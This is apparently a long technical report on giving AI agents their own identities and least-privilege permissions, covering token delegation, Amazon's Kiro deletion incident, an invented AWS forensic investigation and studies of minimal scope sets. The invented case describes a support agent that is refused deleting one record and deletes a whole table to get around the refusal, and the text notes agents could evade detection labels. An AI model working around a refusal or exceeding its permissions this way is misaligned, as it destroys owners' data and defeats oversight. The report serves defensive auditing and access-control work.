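If the repair agent hands part of the work to another agent, a further exchange can place one "act" claim inside another. The outermost claim names the agent now acting, and the inner ones identify who acted before it. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to ignore the inner names when it decides whether to allow a request.

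| | Ravi's login | Own service account | Delegated access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name in the log | Ravi | repair-agent | Both, if the service logs both claims |
| What the agent can do | Whatever Ravi can | Whatever the team granted it, whoever asks | What both may do, if the server enforces the overlap |
| How to stop the agent | End Ravi's session | Disable the account | Disable the agent's account and deal with any tokens already issued |

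Tokens already issued need attention because a token exchange doesn't tightly link the old tokens to the new one. Jones and colleagues note that each implementation decides whether revoking one also revokes the other. If Ravi's employer revokes his original token, the agent's new one may keep working until it expires, which is a good reason to make it short-lived. In the Cost Explorer case, neither account mentions a stolen or leaked credential, so Amazon probably didn't need to rotate any credentials, though it did need to correct the role.

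### Why the scope should be the overlap

In the example, Ravi is allowed to read logs, change settings and delete environments, while the agent is allowed to read logs, change settings and restart services. The token's scope should stay within the overlap, G(user) ∩ G(agent), which is reading logs and changing settings.

If the token carried all of Ravi's permissions, the agent could delete the environment, and its separate name would only make the log more accurate. If the token carried all of the agent's permissions, Ravi could use the agent to restart services, which he isn't allowed to do himself. Limiting the token to the permissions they share prevents both.

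It also means that one misconfigured identity is not enough to cause harm. If Amazon had limited Kiro to the overlap between the engineer's permissions and its own in December, the mistake in the engineer's role would not by itself have let Kiro delete the environment, because Kiro's own permissions would also have had to include deletion. They might have included it, since rebuilding environments is a plausible job for a coding agent. The overlap can still be wider than the task needs, so the server should narrow it further where it can.

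Token exchange doesn't enforce the overlap by itself. *RFC 8693* suggests using scope to limit abuse but leaves the rules to whoever runs the server. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a client can request and receive a wider scope than an intermediary in the chain held. The authorisation server has to work out the overlap and refuse anything outside it.

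Delegation is also not yet available as a finished product. McGuinness's draft standard, *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), notes that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent a delegated actor across token types. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026), which describes a checkpoint between agents and a company's tools, reports that the most common configuration mistake is to check whether the user's original token was meant for the checkpoint, when it was issued for the agent's application.

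Agents on an engineer's own computer are even harder to tell apart from the engineer, because they run alongside the engineer's tools and credentials. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a demonstration for AWS that detects coding agents by the labels they leave in their environment when they start another program. The AWS record then lists the user, the agent and the agent's session separately, so a company could write a rule that allows the engineer to take an action but blocks the agent from taking it. Steele calls the detection "best-effort", since an agent could evade it by starting the program without the labels. It would probably be enough for an agent like Kiro, which nobody has accused of evading detection.

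In December 2026 AWS previewed separate identities for agents. The Taiwanese news report *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* (林, 2026) lists three AWS services that support them so far, all for software running in the cloud. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) quotes Amazon's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". That is a sensible upper limit, but by the Financial Times account Kiro already met it in December 2025, when it had the same access as the engineer, who had too much.

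### What Microsoft recommends

Microsoft's July 2026 guidance would rule out letting an agent act under an engineer's role. It recommends a dedicated identity for each agent, with a named owner and a written purpose. Roles should match small units of work, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than teams or departments. If a job involves both finding and fixing a fault, Microsoft advises using different roles or tools for reading and writing.

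Microsoft's most relevant advice for the Cost Explorer case is to require extra approval for high-impact actions, such as deletion, export and privilege changes. Under that rule, Kiro could have investigated the fault and changed a setting on its own, but would have needed approval before deleting an environment. Microsoft also recommends granting higher privileges only while a task needs them and removing them automatically afterwards.

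Microsoft recommends logging the agent's identity, the role it used, its effective scope, the resource, the action, the time and any user it acted for. The log should also include an identifier that links the agent's instruction to the tool call and to the system that carried it out. Microsoft also advises companies to practise disabling an agent and rotating its credentials before they need to.

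### Was the cause access control or AI?

Amazon's argument is strong on prevention. If the correct role did not include permission to delete the environment, AWS's servers would have refused the request under that role, whether it came from Kiro, a script or the engineer. In that case, the harm required the excess permission, which Amazon could remove without improving Kiro. Only the role's settings and the task description could confirm this, and Amazon has published neither.

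Mandatory peer review also works regardless of who or what makes the mistake. It is a normal remedy for user error, so Amazon's choice of it isn't evidence for or against that explanation, although The Decoder wrote that the timing of the new safeguards "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. The value of the review depends on what the reviewer approves. A colleague who approves each change can see the deletion, but one who approves production access before the work begins may do so before the agent has decided to delete anything. Amazon's phrase "peer review for production access" could mean either.

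Amazon's argument that "the same issue" could occur with manual action shows that people can also do damage with permissions they should not have, but not how often they do so compared with agents. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 tasks a month under a role that is too broad. If engineers do damage with the extra permissions in one task in 10,000, the company has an incident about every ten months. If agents do so in one task in 500, it has two a month. The role and the fix are the same in both cases, but leaving the role uncorrected would lead to twenty times as many incidents with agents.

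AWS's security blog gives some reason to expect a difference between a person and an agent using the same role. It makes much the same point as Qovery about developers' broad permissions, which is that an agent that inherits them works without the developer's judgment and "at machine speed". On that view, a role can be tolerable for a person but reckless for an agent, so it is hard to separate the access-control fault from the fact that an agent was using the role.

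Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the same error but didn't. That is true of the December incident, but one incident is almost no evidence about error rates, and people delete the wrong thing too, as Railway's customer did. The spread of AI tools inside Amazon gives some support to the company's claim of coincidence. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon's leadership set a goal of 80 percent weekly use for Kiro. If most engineers use an agent every week, agents will be involved in many incidents even if they are no more error-prone than people.

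Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures. In March 2026, after more incidents, it again blamed a user error, said its systems had let the effects spread too far, and said that only one of the incidents involved AI. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was deleted before the meeting the document was prepared for. It may have been deleted because it was wrong or because it was embarrassing.

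The number of damaging mistakes per change, counted separately for agents and people, would be much better evidence. Researchers have begun to measure in experiments how often agents choose more privilege than they need, but a company would want figures for its own systems. Cloud logs alone can't provide those figures while agents work under engineers' roles, because the logs record changes by agents and by people under the engineers' names.

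## An AWS account: reconstructing an agent's identity and permissions from the logs

When an agent has its own role, an investigator can use a cloud log to tell its actions from people's. But the log doesn't show why the agent made each request, and someone may have changed the agent's permissions since. The incident below is invented, but the AWS log fields, rules and limits are real.

A furniture shop keeps customers' return requests in a table called `Returns` in DynamoDB, one of AWS's database services. An AI support agent handles customer tickets under a role called `support-agent`. On the afternoon of Tuesday 10 November 2026, the shop's staff notice that the table is gone. They restore it from a backup that evening, and an investigator starts work the next morning.

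### Step 1: find the deletion

CloudTrail is AWS's audit log. Deleting a DynamoDB table is among the actions that AWS logs by default, so the investigator searches for `DeleteTable` events that name `Returns` and finds one. Shortened, it looks like this:

```
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-10T14:32:07Z",
  "eventSource": "dynamodb.amazonaws.com",
  "eventName": "DeleteTable",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
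    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/support-agent/ticket-4417",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2",
    "sessionContext": {
      "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "support-agent" },
      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-10T14:29:40Z" },
      "sourceIdentity": "leila"
    }
  },
  "requestParameters": { "tableName": "Returns" },
  "responseElements": { "tableDescription": { "tableStatus": "DELETING" } }
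}
```

The `eventSource` field gives the service that received the request and `eventName` the action, as AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events* explains. The record has no error code and the table's status is "DELETING", so AWS carried out the request. The rest of the evidence is in `userIdentity`, whose fields AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* defines:

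- `type` is the kind of identity. "AssumedRole" means that the caller used a role's temporary credentials. "IAMUser" would mean a user's own credentials, and "Root" the credentials of the AWS account itself.
- `sessionIssuer` gives the role, `support-agent`.
- The last part of `arn`, `ticket-4417`, is the session name, a label that the caller chose when it took on the role.
- `accessKeyId` identifies the temporary credentials that signed the request. It is not secret, because signing a request also takes a secret key that the log leaves out.
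- `creationDate` is when AWS issued those credentials, about two and a half minutes before the deletion.
- `sourceIdentity` is a name meant to identify whoever was originally behind the session.

Credentials must exist before anyone can use them, so a quick check is to compare their creation date with the date of the event. In the sample `DeleteTable` record in AWS's *Understanding DynamoDB log file entries*, the credentials were created on 28 May 2015, but the deletion is dated 4 May that year. The mismatch is harmless in documentation, but in a real log it would need explaining.

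If an agent works for someone who signed in through AWS's central login service, an `onBehalfOf` field can give that user's ID. This partly substitutes for a delegated token that names both user and agent. If an outside vendor acts in a customer's account through what AWS calls temporary delegated access, the record shows the customer's role and the vendor's account number, which is listed under `invokedByDelegate`. That number identifies the vendor, but not which of its agents or employees sent the request.

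### Step 2: follow the session back to whoever started it

The record of the deletion contains the name Leila, but AWS did not check that Leila asked for anything. To find out where the name came from, the investigator looks for the request that opened the session.

Programs take on a role by calling the AWS operation `AssumeRole`. CloudTrail records the call and most of the reply, including the ID of the new access key but not its secret part. The investigator searches the `AssumeRole` records for the key ID `ASIAEXAMPLE7Q2` and finds a call at 14:29:40. The call specified the role `support-agent`, the session name `ticket-4417` and the source identity `leila`. AWS returned credentials that expired at 14:59:40, so by the next morning there is no live session to end.

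The caller was another role, `ticket-dispatcher`, which belongs to the program that hands tickets to the agent. That role's session name is a server's ID, because AWS issues a server's credentials under that ID. CloudTrail therefore traces the call only as far as the server. Identifying the person behind it requires the dispatcher's own records, which show that Leila from customer support assigned ticket 4417 to the agent at 14:29:38.

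Without a source identity, an investigator would have needed the key to link the deletion to the start of the session. According to a table in AWS's guide to these records, the record of a user's `AssumeRole` call includes the user's name, but the records of later requests carry "Role identity only (no user)". A source identity fills this gap because it stays with the session, even if the program uses one role to assume another. AWS rejects any attempt to change it during that switch.

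That makes the name durable, but it can still be wrong. In AWS's example, an administrator requires users to give their own user name as the source identity when they take on a role. In the shop, the dispatcher fills in the name for someone else. If a bug attached the previous ticket's owner to each new session, every CloudTrail record from those sessions would contain the wrong name. The session name can be wrong for the same reason. An administrator can require a certain session name through the role's trust policy, the rules on who may take on the role, but the dispatcher still decides which ticket number goes into it.

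The search is harder if the two roles belong to different AWS accounts. Both accounts record a successful `AssumeRole` call, but the role owner's log identifies a calling user only by account number and an internal ID, so the investigator needs the other account's log to learn the name. If AWS refuses the call, the role owner's log doesn't record it, so an agent could try another account's roles one after another and leave a record of the failures only in its own account.

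### Step 3: match the session to the agent's run log

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* distinguishes four layers of an agent's identity: the agent as an entry in a directory, the role it runs under, the single call with its session credentials, and the user it acts for. The shop's CloudTrail records cover the role, the session and, if the dispatcher is right, the user. They don't show which model was running or what it had read, so the investigator also needs the agent's run log, which records prompts, tool calls and results.

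The dispatcher wrote the session name and key ID at the top of each run log, so the investigator can pick out the right run and line up the two records by time:

| Time (UTC) | Agent's run log | CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|
| 14:29:38 | Ticket from Leila: a customer filed the same return twice, please delete the duplicate | Nothing |
| 14:29:40 | Run starts | `AssumeRole`, session `ticket-4417` |
| 14:30:15 | Reads `Returns` and finds both entries | Nothing |
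| 14:31:02 | Tries to delete one entry, and AWS refuses | Nothing |
| 14:31:20 | Plans to rebuild the table without the duplicate, and reads all of it | Nothing |
| 14:32:07 | Deletes the table | `DeleteTable`, accepted |
| 14:32:31 | Tries to create a new table, and AWS refuses | `CreateTable`, refused |

From CloudTrail alone, the agent would seem to have assumed a role and destroyed a table for no reason. The run log shows that it had been refused a minute earlier and had made a bad plan to get around the refusal. The agent wrote that plan before it acted, so the plan is better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession", which was written afterwards.

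The shop had not switched on CloudTrail's logging for *data events*, which include reading, changing or deleting a single entry. This explains three of the blank cells in the right-hand column.

Time is the weakest of the three links between the run log and CloudTrail. The clocks on the agent's server and at AWS may differ by a second or two, and a busy agent can send dozens of requests in that time. The key ID is a stronger link, but AWS notes that for security reasons it may be missing from a record or appear as an empty string. If the run log also stores the request ID that AWS returns with each reply, the investigator can match individual requests, because CloudTrail records the same ID. Saving the request ID takes one line of code, which has to be in place before the incident.

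### Step 4: rebuild the permissions in force at 14:32

On Wednesday morning `support-agent` cannot delete tables. An investigator who went by the role's current policy would conclude that the deletion was impossible.

AWS has a service for this problem, AWS Config, which keeps a history of how resources were set up. When AWS extended it to roles and policies, AWS's security blog explained that customers could now find out whether "certain actions were permitted at any point in the past". There are several ways to be without that history:

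- The recorder leaves out users, groups, roles and policies unless the customer asks for them, according to AWS's *put_configuration_recorder*.
- In some newer regions, among them Zurich, Spain and Tel Aviv, AWS cannot record them at all. A company that works only in Zurich has to switch on recording in an older region.
- AWS keeps the history for seven years by default, but a customer can cut that to 30 days, and nothing accumulates while recording is off.
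- A customer can choose daily recording, which is cheaper than continuous recording and keeps only the latest state from each 24 hours, if it differs from the state before.

CloudTrail logs changes to permissions, and it contains two for the `support-agent` role on 10 November. At 11:05 an engineer, Tom, added a line to the role's policy, and at 15:10, after the table was gone, he removed it. The shop's own history of its roles shows no change that day, because it is recorded daily and the policy had returned to its original text by the end of the day. Each CloudTrail record includes the full text of the policy, so the investigator can read exactly what applied between the two changes.

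The line allowed `dynamodb:*Table` on every table. The agent's calls to `DescribeTable`, which looks up a table's settings, had kept failing with access errors, and Tom used an asterisk to save time. At least seven DynamoDB actions have names that end in "Table", including `DeleteTable`. AWS's guidance for agents warns against this habit of widening permissions in response to access errors without checking whether the agent should be attempting the action.

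AWS publishes a query for such changes, which searches CloudTrail for change requests that contain the role's name. It would have found Tom's edits, because he changed a policy written directly into the role. But many companies keep separate policies and attach each one to several roles. The request to edit one contains the policy's name but not the names of the roles that use it, so the query would miss it. The investigator also has to list the policies that were attached to the role at the time and search for each one.

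### How AWS combines policies

The role's own policy is only one of the documents that decide what an agent can do. For a request by a role within a single account, the usual rule comes to this:

G = ((I ∪ R) ∩ B ∩ O ∩ S) \ D

- I is what the identity policies allow, meaning the policies attached to the role.
- R is what resource policies allow the role. These are attached to the thing the role wants to use, such as a table.
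- B is the permission boundary, a ceiling that an administrator sets for the role.
- O is the set of organisation limits, which a company applies across its AWS accounts.
- S is the session policy, which a program can pass when it takes on the role to narrow that one session.
- D is everything that any of these policies explicitly denies.

AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* explains that permission from either an identity policy or a resource policy is enough. Permissions boundaries, session policies and organisation limits can only take permissions away, and a missing boundary or session policy imposes no limit. AWS refuses anything that no policy allows, and a single explicit denial overrides every permission.

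The investigator finds that the shop had set a boundary that allowed all DynamoDB actions and nothing else. Its organisation policy allowed everything, but explicitly denied creating tables outside the shop's deployment system. The `Orders` table had a resource policy that let `support-agent` read it. The dispatcher had passed no session policy. At 14:32 the permissions therefore worked out as follows:

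| Action | Role's policy | Table's own policy | Boundary | Organisation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read or change a return | allows | no mention | allows | allows | allowed |
| Delete one return | no mention | no mention | allows | allows | refused |
| Read an order | no mention | allows | allows | allows | allowed |
| Delete a table | allows | no mention | allows | allows | allowed |
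| Create a table | allows | no mention | allows | denies | refused |
| Email a customer | allows | no mention | no mention | allows | refused |

Anyone who read only the role's policy would get three of the six rows wrong. They would think the agent could create tables and email customers, and would not know that it could read orders. The damage happened because the agent could delete a table but not create one, so it could not finish rebuilding `Returns`.

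AWS (2025) describes exceptions to the formula. If a resource policy grants access to one session of a role instead of the role itself, the action is allowed even when the boundary or session policy doesn't mention it, although an explicit denial still blocks it. An encryption key's own policy has to allow access, whatever the role's policy permits. Requests from one account to another follow separate rules.

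Policies can also contain conditions, such as a permitted network, region or time of day, or a required resource tag. CloudTrail records the time, region and network address of each request. Tags are harder to recover, because someone may have changed them since the request, and here the original table no longer exists.

The investigator can test the rebuilt policies by checking that they allow every request AWS accepted that afternoon and deny every request it refused. If they denied the `DeleteTable` request that AWS accepted at 14:32, the investigator would know that a policy was missing, perhaps an organisation policy, whose changes appear in a different account's log. This test can't check permissions that the agent never tried to use. A policy change made seconds before a request may not have applied to it, because AWS needs a little time to spread new policies to all its servers.

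### Step 5: compare granted, needed and used permissions

The investigator can now fill in the three sets. Leila's ticket asked only to remove a duplicate return, so N consists of reading returns and deleting a return. G includes reading returns but not deleting them. It also includes changing returns, reading orders and the table actions that Tom's asterisk allowed. U consists of reading returns and deleting a table.

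Deleting the table was both excess and overreach, as at PocketOS. Unlike the agent there, this one lacked a permission it needed (N \ G). If it had been able to delete a single return, it would presumably have done so and closed the ticket. Removing Tom's line stops the agent from deleting tables, but leaves it unable to do a job that staff will give it again. The shop should add permission to delete single returns, although a confused agent could then delete many of them one at a time.

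In an account with thousands of roles, nobody can repeat this process for each one. AWS offers two tools that work from past activity, but their results are easy to misread after an incident.

The first is *last-accessed information*, which lists the services that a role's policies allow and when the role last tried to use each of them. It also gives a date for many management actions, such as creating or deleting a table. It covers at least 400 days for services in most regions. According to AWS, it includes attempts that were refused and doesn't cover actions on data. It is also based only on the policies attached to the identity, so permissions from a resource policy, like the shop agent's access to orders, don't appear.

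The second tool writes a new policy based on what a role did over up to 90 days. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool reads CloudTrail, includes actions that AWS refused, and leaves out data events. If Tom ran it for `support-agent` on Wednesday, the draft would probably allow deleting tables, because the agent did that on Tuesday, and creating them, because it tried to. Reading and changing returns are data events, so the policy would block most of the agent's job unless Tom added those actions by hand.

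AWS tells customers to use CloudTrail for auditing, not this tool, but its guidance for agents recommends the tool as a "data-driven baseline" for deciding what an agent's role should contain. The two pieces of advice are compatible as long as a person removes the mistakes from the tool's draft and fills in the gaps, rather than treating the draft as N.

An unused permission can also mislead, because the agent may still need it. Suppose the agent needs a certain permission about twice a year, at random times. The chance that it goes unused in any 90-day period is e^(−90/182.5), or about 61%. Over 400 days, the chance falls to about 11%. Seasonal jobs are worse, because a 90-day period that ends on 10 November always misses the returns that follow Christmas. In AWS's *Example scenarios for using last accessed information*, an administrator waits 90 days before checking what his developers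 have used. That seems sensible for developers who do similar work every week, but rather short for an agent whose tasks depend on what customers ask.

Investigators can use usage data to find candidates for revocation. If a role has held a permission for 400 days without using it, somebody should have to explain why the role has it, since the usage data can't show the reason.

### What defeats the method

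**Actions on data.** AWS doesn't log data events by default, and it charges extra to log them. If the agent had emptied `Returns` one entry at a time, the default log would not have recorded it. Logging data events only for the few tables that an agent can write to limits the cost. Even then, the log shows which entry the agent touched but omits most of its contents, so it can't show what a customer's return contained before the agent changed it.

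DynamoDB can also delete each entry after an expiry time stored in a field the customer chooses. CloudTrail logs the choice of field but not the deletions that follow, even with data events switched on. If an agent chose the wrong field, such as the date each return was filed, DynamoDB could delete most of the table, and CloudTrail would log only the change of settings.

**Expired records.** According to AWS, customers can search only the past 90 days of events unless they set up a *trail*, which copies events into their own storage. Without a trail, the record of the shop's deletion would be gone by 9 February 2027. Data events never appear in the 90-day history. Steps 2 and 4 may need records from long before the incident, because somebody could have widened the role's permissions a year earlier. An investigator who has only the record of the deletion may be unable to tell who granted the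 permissions that allowed it.

If three agents share the role `support-agent` but each opens its own session, you can still tell them apart by access key. If they run on one server and all use the credentials that AWS gives that server, they share the role, the session name and the key. You can then distinguish their requests only by the time and the name of the software that sent them, and that name is probably the same for all three. Run logs that include request IDs would still show which agent made each request.

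**Without the run log**, the investigator could still have established that `support-agent` deleted the table in a session for ticket 4417, and read the ticket. But they would not have found the refusal at 14:31, because it was a data event. The shop would probably have blamed the agent and Tom's asterisk, and missed the permission the agent lacked.

Many organisations appear to be in this position. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, and 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The survey's sponsor is probably Illumio, which sells security software for limiting what systems can reach, since one of its vice-presidents supplies the commentary. The 49% may well be too high, because respondents were describing their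 own organisations, and anyone who relies on AWS's default settings cannot audit every action, even if they believe they can.

### GitHub, Google Cloud and Microsoft Entra

The same five steps work outside AWS, but which steps are easy depends on the logs. Google Cloud's audit log entries usually include the permission Google checked and whether the identity had it, which saves part of step 4. If one account acted through another, the entry can list the chain of accounts, which helps with step 2. By default, however, Google leaves most data reads out of its logs.

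GitHub's audit log for large customers can include a hash of the token used for a request, which identifies the token without revealing it. An owner who finds a leaked token can compute its hash and search the log for everything done with it. PocketOS could not have done this with the fields Railway documents. GitHub keeps records of copying and uploading code for only a few days, so an investigator who suspects that an agent copied a repository has to check those records before they are deleted.

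Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, mainly records sign-ins and changes to its own directory. It logs sign-ins by people and programs separately, so an agent with its own identity is easy to find. The agent's actions after signing in are in the logs of the services it used. If it deleted a message, for example, the service that holds the message has the record, and the investigator has to join the two logs through a token or session identifier.

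## Google and Microsoft permission tables: finding the smallest set that a task needs

The investigator at the furniture shop could list the needed permissions (N) one by one, because an AWS policy can name a single action, such as deleting one entry. For an agent that works with someone's mail, files or calendar, the developer usually picks from a fixed list of scopes. Each scope covers many kinds of request, and there may be no scope that matches the task. Google and Microsoft publish tables showing which scopes authorise each request, so an investigator can work out whether a narrower choice existed.

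### How the tables work

Google publishes a machine-readable description of each of its APIs. For every *method* (one kind of request, such as reading a calendar event), the description lists the scopes that authorise it. A request needs only one of these scopes, and the developer chooses which. In its public list of scopes, Google notes that many overlap and recommends choosing one that isn't "sensitive", its label for scopes whose use it has to review.

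An investigator can also read the tables in reverse, from scope to method. Google's *Tips on using APIs Discovery Service* (2012) describes how to look up a token's scopes and then find every method they authorise. After an incident, this gives a list of the token's granted permissions (G). Doing the lookup before revoking the token is safer, because the service may not return the scopes of a revoked token.

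Microsoft publishes similar tables for Graph, its shared interface to mail, files, user accounts and other company data. It divides permissions into *delegated permissions*, for agents that act for a signed-in user, and *application permissions*, for agents that act in their own name. A delegated permission and an application permission can have the same name but allow different access. For example, `Files.Read.All` lets an agent read every file the user can open if the permission is delegated, but every file in the organisation if it is an application permission. An investigator therefore needs to know both the name and the type of a permission to tell what an agent was allowed to do.

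### Sufficient and minimal sets

Let M(s) be the methods that a scope s authorises, A(F) the methods that a set of scopes F authorises altogether, and T the methods that the task needs. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, defines two terms from these:

- F is *sufficient* if T ⊆ A(F), so the agent can make every request in the task.
- F is *minimal* if it is sufficient and no other sufficient set authorises strictly less. Nobody can remove or narrow anything in it without breaking the task.

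A task often has only one minimal set of permissions. For example, an agent that only reads the signed-in user's profile needs `User.Read`. Microsoft gives this as an example of least privilege, and says that `User.ReadWrite` would make the application over-privileged because it never updates the profile.

Now suppose an IT agent has to list the applications that employees have authorised to use their data, and then authorise one more. Microsoft stores each authorisation as a record. For an agent acting for a signed-in employee, three of its pages give these permissions:

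| Method | `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` | `Directory.ReadWrite.All` | `Directory.Read.All` |
|---|---|---|---|
| List all authorisations | yes | yes | yes, marked "least privileged" |
| Create an authorisation | yes, marked "least privileged" | yes | no |
| List one user's authorisations | yes | not listed | yes, marked "least privileged" |

The first row comes from Microsoft's *List oauth2PermissionGrants (delegated permission grants)*, the second from its page on creating an authorisation and the third from its *List a user's oauth2PermissionGrants*.

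The task needs only the methods in the first two rows, and either `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` or `Directory.ReadWrite.All` is sufficient alone. Neither permission contains the other, so the task has two minimal sets. The tables list the method in the third row for `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` but not for `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which covers hundreds of other requests about users, groups and other parts of the directory. Xu finds the same pair for agents that act in their own name, and counts 11 kinds of request for `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` and 355 for `Directory.ReadWrite.All`.

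Microsoft tells developers to choose the permission marked "least privileged" for each method. A developer following that advice here would request `Directory.Read.All` for the listing and `DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All` for the creation, although the second alone is enough for both. The first, which Microsoft describes as its "highest privileged read-only permission" for directory resources, would needlessly let the agent read nearly the whole directory.

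Two sets can be incomparable in this sense and still be easy to choose between. Both permissions let an agent create an authorisation, and Microsoft's sample request creates one that lets an application act for every user in the organisation. The permission with 11 kinds of request is therefore powerful, but `Directory.ReadWrite.All` has the same power and hundreds of others, so few administrators would hesitate to choose the smaller one.

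They may even be comparable in practice. Microsoft says its tables for directory resources sometimes deliberately omit highly privileged permissions, and it ranks `Directory.ReadWrite.All` as the second most privileged delegated permission for the directory. The server might therefore accept it for the method in the third row. An investigator can check by trying the request with a test account. If Xu's data has the same omissions, some of the incomparable pairs counted there are really nested.

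Xu's example from BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, is a harder choice. To read information about a project, an agent can use either of two scopes:

| Scope | Methods | Services reached | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company that worries about deleted data would choose the read-only scope, while one that worries about leaks would prefer to keep the agent inside fewer services. (The 61 is odd for a scope called read-only. Xu's count goes mainly by the type of web request, so some of those methods may change nothing important.)

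### How often a task has more than one minimal set

Xu downloaded the descriptions of 517 Google APIs with 23,852 methods, and Microsoft's file of 919 Graph permissions. Forty-six percent of the Google methods list more than one scope, and one method lists 73.

A broad scope sometimes contains narrower ones, and servers that follow the specification for MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, are meant to account for this when they check a token. Most pairs of scopes are not related in this way. Xu compared 8,952 pairs in the Google APIs with at least two scopes and found that one scope is strictly broader in 996 of them, about one in nine. In 5,879 pairs the two scopes authorise exactly the same methods, and in 2,077 neither contains the other. In the Microsoft file, neither permission contains the other in 99.7% of pairs, mostly because the permissions concern unrelated things,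 such as mail and device settings.

Unrelated permissions aren't alternatives for the same task, so Xu also generated tasks from the tables. A Google task is either all the methods for one type of resource or two, three or five methods drawn at random from the same API. A Microsoft task is a group of requests whose addresses begin with the same two parts. For each task, Xu's program listed every minimal set of permissions.

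| Tables and tasks | Number of tasks | Tasks with more than one minimal set |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, delegated, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Microsoft, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Microsoft, delegated, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, all methods for one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random methods | 8,340 of each size | 3.4% to 4.0% |

Xu attributes Google's lower rates to its finer scopes. Part of the reason may be that only 202 of the 517 APIs have at least two scopes, so developers have no choice to make when a task uses one of the others. The services that personal assistants use have more complicated scopes. Gmail and Google Calendar each have as many as seven scopes of which none contains another, and Google Chat has 18.

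The rates apply to the tables and don't measure how often deployed agents face the choice. Xu took no tasks from deployed agents because no public record shows which methods they use or how often. An agent that repeats one awkward task all day could face the choice every time, while another might never face it.

Minimal sets for the same task can differ greatly in how many requests they authorise. To edit a message in a Microsoft Teams channel, an agent can hold a permission that covers 6 kinds of request or one that covers 265. In Microsoft's delegated work mode, the widest minimal set authorises a median of 3.6 times as many requests as the narrowest, and over ten times as many in 27.5% of cases. For Google, the median is 2.0.

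Most of these choices are easier than the one in BigQuery. Xu scored each set by how many methods it authorises, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches and whether it includes administrative functions. At least two of these measures gave opposite rankings for 28.7% of the incomparable Google pairs, and for 15.7% and 23.4% of those in the two main Microsoft modes. The measures don't conflict for the remaining pairs, so an administrator who cares only about these four measures has no trade-off to make.

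Microsoft's own risk rating is little help. It rates almost every permission from 1 to 4, and both permissions in the IT agent's task are rated 4. In the two main modes, the levels tie on 67.4% and 74.4% of the incomparable pairs. But they also tie on about 61% of the pairs in which one set contains the other, so the main problem is that four levels are too few. Xu modelled a five-level scale on FORTIS, a benchmark of agents' excess privilege, and applied it to Google's methods. It did worse, tying on more than 90% of the incomparable pairs.

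Adding permissions one step at a time usually works better than it did in the IT agent's example. In 23,448 artificial Google workflows, choosing the narrowest option at each step produced the smallest set for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time. Xu did not run this test on Microsoft's tables.

### MiniScope's integer program

If a task has several minimal sets, software that grants permissions automatically has to choose one. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) gives each scope a weight and selects the sufficient set with the lowest total weight.

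They first arrange an application's scopes in order. If scope t authorises everything that scope s does and more, t is above s, and the parent of s is the smallest such t. Scope names are a poor guide to this order. In Outlook's tables, `Mail.Read` is not a narrower version of `Mail.ReadWrite`, although its name suggests it is. Scopes on different branches can also authorise the same method, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods. Picking the narrowest scope for each method and combining the results can therefore grant more access than the task needs, as it did for the IT agent.

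MiniScope instead solves an *integer program*, a problem in which the unknowns are whole numbers and the aim is to make a total as small as possible. Let x(s) be 1 if the agent receives scope s and 0 if it doesn't. Because a broad scope covers whatever the scopes below it cover, the program comes to this:

```
minimise    Σ cost(s) · x(s)          over all scopes s
subject to  Σ x(s) ≥ 1                over the scopes that authorise m,
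                                      for every method m in the task
            x(s) is 0 or 1
```

The selected set must include at least one suitable scope for each method. Zhu and colleagues base each scope's weight on how many methods it authorises, but developers can substitute other weights.

A small invented case can be solved by hand. The furniture shop's support agent has to summarise a ticket, which means reading the ticket and its comments. The helpdesk software offers three scopes:

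| Scope | Methods | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| manage-tickets (a) | Read a ticket, read comments, change a ticket, delete a ticket | 4 |
| read-tickets (b) | Read a ticket, search tickets, read archived tickets | 3 |
| read-comments (c) | Read comments, read attachments | 2 |

The program minimises 4a + 3b + 2c. Reading the ticket requires a + b ≥ 1, and reading the comments requires a + c ≥ 1. If a = 1, b and c can be 0 and the total is 4. If a = 0, b and c must both be 1 and the total is 5. The program therefore selects manage-tickets, which gives delete permission to an agent that only needs to read.

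Different weights give a different answer. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. If the shop gives each deletion or change a weight of 3, manage-tickets totals 1 + 1 + 3 + 3 = 8, while the two reading scopes still total 5, so the program chooses the reading scopes. It does so whenever a write has more than 1.5 times the weight of a read.

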